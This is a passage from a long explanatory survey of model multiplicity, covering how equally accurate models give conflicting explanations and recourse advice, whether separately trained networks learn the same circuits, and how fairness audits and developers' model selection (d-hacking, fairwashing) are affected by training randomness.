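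Brunet and colleagues kept these effects out of their comparisons by using the same reference and the same sampled subsets for every model, so two identical models would have received identical explanations. The figures above use a sample of 100 real applicants as the reference. When they used the average applicant instead, the rate at which top-three lists differed in the seeds-only credit card experiment rose from 51.1% to 72.1%. The models were the same in both cases, so the measured disagreement between models depends on the explanation method even with these controls.

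### Advice that stops working

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that would have received a different result, such as "you would have been approved with this income". It can help an applicant understand a refusal and serve as advice about what to change, which researchers call recourse. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) gives the example of a rejected applicant who could go from five credit cards to three, cut their debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open savings and retirement accounts.

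Such advice depends on the lender still using the same model when the applicant returns. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a predicted repayment of at least zero, and a borrower is half a standard deviation below average in both income and savings. All three models from the beginning of this section predict −0.5, so the lender would refuse the loan under any of them. Under the savings model, the smallest change that would secure approval is to raise savings by half a standard deviation. If the borrower does this but the lender has switched to the income model, the prediction is still −0.5. If the lender has switched to the third model, the change lowers the prediction to −1. Raising both income and savings by half a standard deviation would secure approval under all three models, but it requires more of the borrower.

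The usual methods look for the smallest change that reverses a decision. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared two such methods with one that directs people towards combinations of features found in real approved applicants. They generated advice with one model and tested it on others whose error was within about five percentage points, using linear models and random forests (large collections of decision trees) on two credit datasets. In almost every comparison, advice based on real approved applicants worked for more of the other models, but it also required larger changes.

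One applicant in their data had been 30 to 59 days late with payments three times and more than 90 days late four times. Under a smallest-change method, the recommended change was to reduce the payments 30 to 59 days late from three to two and increase those 60 to 89 days late from zero to two. This would have produced a favourable prediction, but no sensible lender would recommend it. Under the method based on realistic applicants, the recommended change was to have no late payments at all.

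Neural networks make the problem harder. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) tested counterfactuals on networks retrained with a new seed or with one training record changed. In the worst case, the counterfactuals failed 94% of the time. For linear models, moving further past the cutoff makes advice safer, because there is only one boundary between approval and refusal. A neural network can have many boundaries, so moving away from one may bring the applicant close to another. In these experiments, with one exception, the size of the recommended change explained only about 5% of the variation in how often advice failed.

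Black and colleagues therefore search for nearby points where the network is confident and its output changes slowly with the input. In their experiments, the resulting advice was more consistent than that of other methods and still required relatively small changes to the input. Their proof covers only limited changes to the network's last layer, with the rest held fixed, so it gives no guarantee for a network trained from a new seed. Researchers have since proposed many other ways to make advice robust, which *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) surveys. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) treats the task as a compromise between several goals.

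Robust advice can include changes that affect the models' predictions but not the outcome itself. In the lending example, telling people to increase both income and savings works under all three models, but the extra savings do nothing for repayment. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that advice should ideally rest on models of what causes the outcome. A lender that can't build such a model can at least tell applicants how long its advice will remain valid. Brunet and colleagues argue that without some such guarantee, explanations may be of very little use to recipients, or even harmful.

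### Reporting only what good models share

One response to conflicting explanations is to report only the statements that hold for every good model. For the borrower who is one standard deviation above average in both features, the share due to income ranges from about 0 to 2 across all linear models within the 10% tolerance, and the share due to savings from about −1 to 1. Savings therefore raise the prediction in some good models and lower it in others. But the two shares add up to between 0.68 and 1.32, so income and savings together raise the prediction in every good model. This statement is less specific than any single attribution, but it doesn't depend on which good model the lender chose.

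Even a summary of all good models can be unstable, because its extremes come from models that barely qualify. If the correlation between income and savings were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the upper end of the range for reliance on income would fall from 8.1 to about 6.1. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows that earlier importance measures for Rashomon sets can change when the data change slightly. It proposes a measure designed to be more stable, which is the distribution of a feature's importance across the good models.

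Averaging is another option. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) combines several models so that their explanations vary less. But an average can hide disagreement between models. Averaging the income and savings models would give each feature half the credit, although neither model divides it that way. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting, alongside any average, how much the individual attributions vary or how often each feature ranks among the most important.

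Good models can all agree on a statement that is false of the world. Suppose people with secure jobs are more likely to repay, and also have higher incomes and savings. Without data on job security, every good model may rely on income and savings even if neither affects repayment. To study the underlying process more directly, Marx et al. construct a set of explanations that contains the true process's explanation with high probability. As with any consensus, though, the set may be too broad for us to learn much about a particular feature.

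Reporting only the reasons that good models share also omits information the applicant may need. If a lender used the savings model to refuse someone a loan, the refusal depended on their savings, even though other good models would have ignored savings. The report would leave savings out, so the applicant would not learn what decided their case.

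## Do separately trained networks compute in the same way?

Mechanistic interpretability studies a trained network's units, weights and intermediate results to try to find the algorithm that takes it from inputs to answer. A feature attribution does not describe this algorithm. A circuit is a group of connected components that performs a recognisable task. Finding one can take a lot of work, so it matters whether the next training run will produce the same circuit.

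Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two versions of the claim that separately trained networks compute in the same way. Strong universality means that networks trained in similar ways contain the same circuits. Weak universality means that they share general principles, but each network implements them somewhat arbitrarily.

### The clock and the pizza

Much of the evidence comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed total, as hours do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Two networks that get all 3,481 possible input pairs right never disagree, so any multiplicity between them is procedural, meaning that they differ only in how they compute the answers.

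Zhong and colleagues describe two algorithms that both begin by placing the numbers on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. In general, the number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w sets the spacing between numbers.

The clock algorithm adds the angles. The sum of 300° and 90° is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. Because the network stores coordinates and not angles, it has to use identities such as

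cos(wa + wb) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb.

This requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other. A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that controls how much each position in the input draws on the others. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest for the correct answer.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is inside the circle, at 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30°, the position of 1. For other pairs with the same sum, the midpoint may lie in the opposite direction, at 195°, but doubling that gives 390°, which is again the position of 1. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network only has to work out which line it is. These lines divide the disc into slices, like a pizza.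 The calculation needs absolute values, which ordinary hidden units can easily produce, and the score is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other, so on a 12-hour clock the algorithm can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. Zhong and colleagues tested one pizza network with only some of its six circles. It was right 32.8% of the time with one circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with all six.

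The network's design largely determined which algorithm it learned. Zhong and colleagues varied an "attention rate" from 0, where attention is constant, to 1, where the network learns it freely. Networks with low rates mostly learned the pizza algorithm, while those with high rates mostly learned the clock. The transition was sharp and occurred at higher rates in wider networks. Some networks may combine the two algorithms.

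But neither algorithm describes most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on clear circles, and no more than 12% of the deeper ones did. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left analysing those networks to later work.

### When do two networks use the same algorithm?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and pizza networks are alike. They grouped all the hidden units that use the same spacing and studied each group as a whole. In a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, the inputs to the hidden units formed a disc, as in a pizza network. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs gave nearly identical results. They conclude that the pure clock algorithm is possible in theory but does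 not arise in practice.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes a single template that covers both designs, as well as simpler networks without attention. The template resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, for example, only 1 leaves a remainder of 1 both when divided by 3 and when divided by 4. Similarly, each group of units narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and several groups together identify the right one.

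Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues point out that programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures. But the details can matter. Zhong and colleagues measured how similarly a network's output responds to small changes in its two inputs, and found a similarity of 99% in their example of a pizza network and 33% in their example of a clock network. Anyone predicting what happens when a component changes has to account for this difference, even if both networks fit the same template.

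Mechanisms can differ much more than these two do. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compares a lookup table, which stores separate scores for every pair of numbers a and b, with a shared rule that depends only on the difference between a proposed answer and a + b. The two can give identical outputs, but with 59 numbers, small changes to the parameters can alter the table's outputs in 201,898 independent ways and the shared rule's in only 58.

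### What recurs from seed to seed

Chughtai and colleagues kept the design fixed and changed the random seed. In their main task, the network receives two ways of reordering five objects and must name the one reordering, out of 120 possible, that has the same effect as doing one after the other. They concluded that all their networks use one general method, which converts each reordering into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with each possible answer.

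There are only a few basic ways to convert the reorderings into matrices, and the networks differed in which ones they learned. Over 50 seeds, most networks learned two, typically the same two, but some learned others or more than two, and the order of learning also varied. In modular addition, each basic conversion corresponds to a spacing of the numbers on the circle, so two networks can use the same method with different spacings. Chughtai and colleagues see these results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

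The task may explain why the general pattern recurs. According to *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026), a network that has learned that the order and grouping of the numbers don't matter will naturally arrange them in a closed loop. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) used a quite different training method and found the same wave-shaped weights. Recognising photographs has no comparably simple structure, so networks trained to do it may have less in common.

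Researchers also dispute the general method that Chughtai and colleagues found. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on the same reordering task under identical conditions and found circuits that sort the reorderings into sets called cosets, instead of the matrix method. Yet the matrix explanation had done well in demanding tests. In one network, keeping only the part of the output that this explanation predicted reduced the test loss by 70%.

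### One network, many explanations

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the usual tests can single out one explanation even for a single fixed network, which statisticians would call a question of identifiability. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is "yes". The network is small enough that they could check every possible circuit.

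They removed different parts of the network and tested whether the rest still gave the right answers. In 85 cases it did, so the network contains 85 circuits that each compute XOR perfectly. They then counted the ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the units' activity. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

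Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR, for example, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". To test whether certain units hold the result of one step, researchers replace those units' activity with their activity on another input and check that the output changes as it should under the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms, and 159 ways of matching them to the network passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

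More than one explanation of a single network can pass the same tests, which makes networks harder to compare. If researchers report different circuits in two networks, the networks may compute differently, or the researchers may have picked different explanations that would both have passed in either network. This problem is distinct from model multiplicity because it arises even when there is only one model.

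The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer units spare. Networks trained on richer tasks might therefore allow fewer explanations than their size suggests. Still, in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

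How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may be good enough for predicting or controlling a network even if it is not unique. But anyone who claims to have found *the* algorithm has to rule out the alternatives, and a repeatable search method does not do that. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that returned circuits with an average overlap of 97% across runs with 40 different seeds, but circuits that the method never returns might pass the same tests.

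### Features that depend on the tool

Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for meaningful combinations of units. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activity of the first. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each pattern of activity x with only a few of them:

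x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ, with most of the zⱼ equal to zero.

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and zⱼ is how strongly that feature is active. Researchers then examine the texts that activate a feature to work out what it represents.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same language model and the same data, changing only the autoencoder's seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if the cosine similarity with its match was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. Two autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with a larger dictionary of 131,000 features, shared 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on the small model, about 35% of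 the features in each one appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features were still meaningful. One, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single autoencoder therefore misses features that another would find. The overlap between autoencoders fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training, and it was higher for autoencoders that used an older penalty to keep most features inactive.

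These results set a baseline for comparing language models. If autoencoders trained separately on two models share only 40% of their features, that is weak evidence that the models differ, because two autoencoders trained on the same model may share no more than that.

### Do representations converge?

Researchers can also compare networks without first naming their features. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained small language models from new seeds, 50 times for most designs. They compared the models' attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens each token draws on. Each head was matched with the most similar one in the same layer of another run. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. These figures could overstate how well the heads correspond, because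 several heads may match the same counterpart.

The residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, was more similar between runs than the heads were. But Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for it, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They also found that switching to AdamW, a training method that handles weight decay differently, made the heads of deeper models more consistent. Performance hardly changed, so developers may be able to make mechanisms more repeatable without giving up accuracy.

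Some apparent differences between networks come only from the choice of coordinates, just as two maps can show the same towns when one has north at the top and the other has east. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that two language models trained from different random seeds learn the same features in this sense, because the directions of their features match after a suitable rotation.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the broader platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of the world, even if some models process images and others text. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, they tested this by checking whether different models place the same items close together. For example, one could take 1,000 captioned photographs, find each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in an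 image model, and count how many of those neighbours have captions among the ten nearest to the original photograph's caption in a language model. Unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours by chance.

Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. They corrected for this by shuffling which items correspond in the two models and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger models largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry, which depend on how far apart items are, but remained for measures of shared neighbours, which depend on which items are close together.

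If one model places a cat, a dog, a car and a lorry at positions 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 3 and 4, every item has the same nearest neighbour in both, but the distance from the cat to the car is 10 in one and 3 in the other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the similarity measures differ in what they compare as well as in whether they assess local or overall structure, so it is not obvious how to interpret the contrast. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, likewise attribute conflicting findings to different criteria for similarity. They find that the training procedure and its objective determine which criteria separately trained models reliably meet.

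Agreement on any of these measures would not show that two networks use the same algorithm, because the measures compare representations, which are intermediate results, rather than the steps that lead from one result to the next. Clock and pizza networks both begin with numbers on circles and end with correct answers, so a comparison at either end could make them look almost identical, whatever happens in between. Agreement also does not show that the networks represent the world correctly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlations for genuine representation.

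### Building the explanation into training

All these methods examine networks after training. In August 2026, the company Guide Labs reported an attempt to restrict the range of internal solutions during training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They first compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts that people can recognise, and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. They then added a component near the model's output that divides the score of each possible token into contributions from the concepts, plus a remainder:

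score = Σ (contribution of each concept) + remainder.

The concepts are part of the calculation, so changing one directly affects the output. On average, the model performed within about 10% of open models of similar size trained with roughly two to 16 times as much computation.

Madsen and colleagues present the design as an answer to the problem that equally accurate models can have conflicting explanations. Retraining would change the weights but not the concepts or the formula for dividing up the score.

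That gives the explanations a common vocabulary, but they can still differ between runs. If a token's score is 3, one run might attribute 2 points to "sports" and 1 to the remainder, while another does the reverse. The layers that calculate the concepts can also work differently in each run, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make every unit or attention head understandable. Testing whether the design makes explanations more consistent would require training the model several times and comparing each concept's contribution to the same outputs.

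## What can an audit of one model establish?

An auditor who tests a finished model learns about that model. If a bank's network approves 42% of the women in a test set and 50% of the men, those rates will stay the same for those people as long as the bank changes neither the weights nor the cutoff. The rates may differ if the bank retrains the network next year, or if it had trained the original with another random seed. To learn about those other networks, the auditor has to audit the training pipeline by examining its data, code and settings and measuring how much the resulting models vary.

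A customer who suspects that the current model discriminated against her needs an audit of that model, but a regulator that wants to approve a lending system for several years needs an audit of the pipeline, because the bank retrains the model every few months.

Some findings carry over to retrained models because they concern things that every run shares. If the training data include no borrowers under 25, they are missing whichever random seed is used. A network that does not receive an applicant's postcode still cannot use it directly after retraining. Average accuracy on data similar to the training data usually carries over too, at least when training is stable. But an individual's prediction, the explanation for it, advice about how to reverse it, and performance on unfamiliar inputs can all change, so an auditor has to test them again.

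An audit of one model may not show whether a result is typical. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers. An auditor with only one of them would have found that it did badly on pixelated photographs, but would not have known how badly such classifiers usually do.

A failed test proves that the pipeline can produce a failing model, but a pass is only weak evidence about the next training run. If a share s of runs would fail, n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. Even if 45% of runs would fail, five runs would all pass 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 20 would fail, an auditor needs 59 runs that all pass.

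An audit can go out of date even if the model is not retrained. Developers often recalibrate a finished model, adjusting its probabilities to match observed frequencies. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability*, examined recalibration on nine credit datasets. Recalibration reduced disagreement among models whose probabilities had been badly off, but could increase both disagreement and calibration error among models that were already well calibrated. It could also change individual decisions while the overall scores still passed an audit.

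### One run passes, another fails

Many audits compare how a model treats different groups. A common test, the four-fifths rule from American employment discrimination law, divides the selection rate of the disadvantaged group by that of the advantaged group and treats a result below 80% as a warning sign. *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) gives an example in which a process selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 74%, so the process fails the test. Raghavan and Kim stress that the ratio is not itself a legal rule, although people often use it to judge algorithms.

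Suppose a bank tests two models on 100 men and 50 women. Both approve the same 50 men, and they differ on only two women, one who would repay and one who would default. The first model approves both women and the second refuses both, so each is right about one of them and their accuracy is identical. The first approves 21 women, or 42%, which is 84% of the men's approval rate. The second approves 19, or 38%, which is 76% of the men's rate. Only the first model passes the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 80%.

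Fairness scores do vary like this in practice. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small networks 50 times to predict incomes from American census data. They measured fairness between men and women by "average odds":

average odds gap = ½ × (gap in true positive rates + gap in false positive rates).

This gap varied much more between runs than overall performance did, even when the runs used methods designed to reduce bias. Smaller groups were the most affected. Women with high incomes were the rarest combination of sex and income in the data, and the share whose predictions changed during late training was almost twice that of any other group. A few changed predictions also move a small group's error rate further than a large group's.

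The order of the training data caused most of the variation in fairness scores. When runs shared the same data order but had different starting weights, their scores rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they shared starting weights but not data order, the correlation was 0.04. The most recent training steps had the largest effect. Networks with different histories reached similar scores after training on the same final batches.

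This suggests a way to measure the variation with less computation. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues compared 200 separate runs with versions of the network saved during the last 200 passes of a single run, and found nearly the same distribution of fairness scores. An auditor could therefore test 50 saved versions from one run instead of training 50 networks. The shortcut may fail if the developer lowers the learning rate towards the end of training, since late versions would then hardly differ. Fort and colleagues also found that versions from one run disagree with each other less than separately trained networks do, so the shortcut is less suitable for measuring how individual predictions vary.

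### Is the unfairness real?

If fairness scores vary this much, some reported unfairness may be specific to the model a researcher happened to train. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*. They split each dataset into training and test cases, then trained 101 models, each on a random resample of the training cases drawn with replacement. Each resample repeated some cases and left out about 37% of the training set. They repeated the procedure with ten different splits.

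Self-consistency is the probability that two models, trained with the same procedure on different samples of the data, make the same prediction for a person. Among random forests trained on the COMPAS data, it was below 0.7 for about half the people tested, which means that at least 18% of the models made the minority prediction for each of them. For nearly a quarter of the people it was close to 0.5, so the models were almost evenly split. These figures include the effect of changing the training data, so retraining on identical data with a new seed might produce less disagreement.

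The models' self-consistency on COMPAS was nearly the same for both racial groups, but on an older census dataset it was lower for men than for women. So two groups can have similar error rates while one receives more arbitrary predictions, and an ordinary fairness score would not measure that difference.

Averaged over many logistic regressions on COMPAS, the false positive rate was 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white defendants. This gap of 2.1 percentage points is much smaller than many published ones. Each group's error rate varied widely between models, so a study that tests only a few can easily find a large gap by chance. Cooper and colleagues report that most common benchmarks are close to fair once this variation is accounted for, even without any method for improving fairness. The older census data were one of two exceptions, with average false negative rates of 11.6%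 for men and 5.3% for women.

A small average gap across runs does not mean that each model is fair. Suppose half of all runs have a six-point gap against women and the other half have a six-point gap against men. The average gap is zero, but every model the bank could deploy treats one group worse. The average is useful to a researcher comparing methods because it shows that the pipeline does not consistently favour men or women, but it does not measure the gap in the one model that assesses an applicant.

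Cooper and colleagues also combined the models by majority vote and withheld a prediction when self-consistency was below 0.75. This reduced errors in the predictions that were made, but with random forests on COMPAS it would have withheld predictions for almost half the people. Fairness scores for such a system cover only the people it makes predictions about. Someone else has to decide the other cases, and an auditor would need to check those decisions too.

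### Choosing the model that looks fair

A developer can exploit this variation by training many models and submitting the one with the best fairness score. Suppose every run approves 50 of the 100 men, approves the same 13 of the 50 women and refuses the same 27. The decision for each of the other ten women is effectively a coin toss in each run. An average run approves 18 women, so the women's approval rate is 72% of the men's. To reach 80%, a model must approve at least seven of the ten uncertain cases, which happens in 17% of runs. A developer who trains ten models has an 85% chance of getting at least one that passes. On new applicants, that model's ratio will probably fall back to about 72%, because it passed by luck.

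Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call this discrimination-hacking, by analogy with "p-hacking", in which researchers analyse data in many ways until something looks statistically significant. They trained four types of model on mortgage applications from the Boston area, using a standard method to reduce the gap in approval rates between men and women, and repeated this with ten random splits of the data. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, 20.1 percentage points, compared with 9 to 11 points for the other types. On its most favourable split, its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A developer who reported only that split could make logistic regression look like the fairest type of model, despite its average gap.

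D-hacking can also happen by accident. Discrimination law can encourage developers to search for a fairer model, and they may not realise that the winning model's fairness score is inflated. Accuracy scores can be inflated in the same way. In their review of multiplicity, Ganesh and colleagues warn that choosing among many trained models risks overfitting to the data used for the choice.

Developers also have some freedom in how they score a model. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) showed that changing the evaluation can greatly change the fairness score of the same model. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes the related practice of reporting the metrics on which a model does well and suppressing the others.

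### Explanations that hide the reason

A misleading explanation can make an unfair model look fair. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the term to mean promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. A company might explain a complicated model with a short list of rules that usually gives the same answers. Many such lists may fit the model about equally well, so the company can choose one that does not show how the model disadvantages a group.

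On census income data, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues found a rule list that agreed with the original model on 90.8% of cases. The model's rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 13 percentage points, but the rule list's rates differed by only 5.8. Despite the high agreement, an auditor who saw only the rule list would have underestimated the model's gap by more than half.

Checking how often an explanation matches the model is therefore a weak safeguard. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that misleading explanations could match the model about equally well on people they were not designed for. They suggest measuring how much unfairness varies among all the explanations that match the model closely. If some show almost no gap and others show a large one, a close match is poor evidence that the model is fair. An auditor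 who can query the model can more simply measure the gap in the model's own decisions. This would expose the false impression in the census example, though it would not by itself reveal which features caused the gap.

### Defences and their limits

Fresh test data are the most direct defence against choosing a model that passed by chance, because such a model has no advantage on new data. But the test set has to be large. If a model approves about half of each group, a test with 200 people per group measures the gap in approval rates with a standard error of five percentage points. Reducing that to one point takes 5,000 people per group, who may be impossible to find if one group is a small minority.

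The data should also come from the places where the bank will use the model. When Black, Gillis and Hall trained models on one Boston-area county and tested them in a more rural area nearby, the gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points. The fairest of the four model types in the first area was not the fairest in the second.

Black, Gillis and Hall suggest that a regulator could keep its test data secret. But each result gives a developer some information about the hidden data, and after enough attempts developers can overfit to that data, so the regulator would have to replace it regularly. Black, Gillis and Hall also recommend reporting fairness over several splits, with confidence intervals, as developers already do for accuracy.

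Requiring several metrics makes it harder to hide a weakness by reporting only one number. But common definitions of fairness can conflict, so failing one does not prove a model is unacceptable. Someone has to decide in advance which metrics matter for the task. A "multiverse analysis", which reports the result under every reasonable combination of choices, shows how much a conclusion depends on those choices, but not which of them are right.

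Developers can also keep a record of every model they considered, so that an auditor can see whether the submitted one was typical, but a dishonest developer can leave some out. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, point out that an auditor cannot tell, even from the final model's code and data, which alternatives the developer discarded, but can check whether the model came from a search plan registered in advance. Registration works less well when the developer has already seen the data, because the developer may then base the plan on what worked.

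### Estimating consistency case by case

These defences concern scores for groups. An auditor may also want to know which individual predictions would probably change with another set of models. In September 2026, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, proposed a score for this, intended to help decide which cases a person should review. It uses M models trained with different seeds and S slightly altered versions of the case. If fₖ(x) is model k's probability for one of two classes, then

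consistency = |average of fₖ(x) − ½| − average of |fₖ(x) − fₖ(vⱼ)|,

where v₁ to v_S are the altered versions. The first term is the ensemble margin, the distance between the models' average prediction and the 50% cutoff. The second is the local variability, which measures how much each model's prediction changes when the case changes slightly.

Suppose five models give an applicant an average 80% chance of repaying, and small alterations change their predictions by five percentage points on average. The score is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. If the alterations change the predictions by 20 points instead, the score falls to 0.10. With a threshold of 0.20, the system would accept the prediction in the first case and send it to a human reviewer in the second.

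Banerjee and colleagues tested the score on film reviews, pairs of sentences that might be paraphrases, and tables of income and bank-marketing data. For each combination of dataset and language model, they fine-tuned a pool of 100 models whose error was within three percentage points of the best. They then drew 500 random ensembles of each size from one to 30 and compared them with the full pool.

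On the paraphrase task, about 40% of a single BERT model's mistakes escaped review, compared with about 25% for ensembles of three and 15% for the full pool. Ensembles of ten achieved most of the improvement. The review required a lot of human work, because the rule for setting the threshold allowed the share of cases sent to reviewers to exceed the ensemble's error rate by up to 15 percentage points, for a total of roughly a third of all sentence pairs.

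The score also tracked disagreement in the full pool more closely than did margin or local variability alone, or the earlier stability measure of Hamman and colleagues. However, Banerjee and colleagues seem to have applied that earlier measure to one fixed class, which gives a low score to a confident prediction of the other class. Hamman and colleagues apply it to whichever class the model predicts. For a single model, their original version is close to the new score plus one half, so the clearest advance is the use of several models.

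Banerjee and colleagues prove that a small ensemble will probably give a high score to any case that scores highly across the whole Rashomon set. The proof assumes that every good model's prediction for the case lies within some distance ε₂ of their average, which already rules out severe disagreement. One of the three terms that limit the probability of failure is

2 × exp(−Mε₁² / 8ε₂²),

where ε₁ is how far the ensemble's score may fall short. With ten models, the experiments' value of ε₁ = 0.01, and predictions that all lie within one percentage point of the average, this term alone is 57%. The experiments therefore support the method better than the guarantee does.

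A high score does not rule out a shared mistake, especially since the models in each experiment started from the same pretrained network. The evaluation also assumes that human reviewers are always right.

### What an auditor needs

Auditing a pipeline requires the training data, the code and settings, and enough computing power for several runs. The original seed and data order help the auditor check that the pipeline produced the deployed model. Even then, the tiny arithmetic differences that Summers and Dinneen studied can make an honest developer's run impossible to repeat exactly, so a mismatch doesn't prove deception. To find out how typical the deployed model is, the auditor has to train more models with new seeds.

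If the auditor can't retrain the model, the developer could supply several finished runs or saved versions. The auditor could then compare their group scores and find cases where their predictions differ, but the developer could have chosen favourable ones. Letting the auditor choose the seeds before training would reduce that risk.

An auditor who can only send queries can still measure the current model's error rates on their own test cases, run stress tests, and submit pairs of applications that differ in one feature. They can also resubmit a fixed set of cases after each update to measure churn. If the model returns probabilities, cases near the cutoff deserve particular attention, although confident predictions can also change after retraining.

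An audit's findings can extend to future versions of a model only if there is some limit on how the developer may change it. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies query-based fairness audits of a model whose owner keeps updating it. Such audits are possible whenever the owner must choose from a finite set of models, but not for some infinite sets. All answers from one version of a model come from the same weights, so no number of queries to it can show directly how often another training run would have changed an applicant's result.

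## How should one choose among equally accurate models?

A bank with several equally accurate models can deploy the one that treats men and women most alike, or the one that is easiest to explain. But it then has to tell a refused applicant why it did not deploy a model that would have approved her. Black and colleagues discuss both points in their 2022 paper on model multiplicity.

Developers can also choose by any other property that varies among equally accurate models. They may be able to drop an objectionable feature, such as a postcode that stands in for race, and predict just as well from other features. Or they can prefer a model that relies on things people can change, which would give refused applicants more useful advice. But changing a model's inputs does not reliably change its results. A model without the postcode may refuse exactly the same people, so Black and colleagues advise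 developers who want more equal results to require them explicitly.

Accuracy can't justify choosing one model over others that are equally accurate. As long as people assumed that one model was the most accurate, a lender could say that any other would have made more mistakes, but it can't say that when several are tied. American law requires lenders to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision, but Black and colleagues point out that this only explains what the chosen model did and doesn't justify choosing that model.

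Black and colleagues suggest that developers write a "meta-rule" listing everything an acceptable model must do, with reasons. For loans, it might require over 95% accuracy, features drawn only from recent banking activity, and nearly equal true positive rates across groups. It should also record the developer's limits on time and money, so that others can judge how thorough the search was. Developers could then give refused applicants reasons for the decision. Those reasons may be incomplete, because several models may meet the meta-rule and still conflict, as the Catalan scoring systems did despite meeting the same fairness conditions. For such cases, Black and colleagues distinguish an arbitrary choice, which nobody has thought about, from a random choice, which someone has deliberately left to chance.

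### A duty to search

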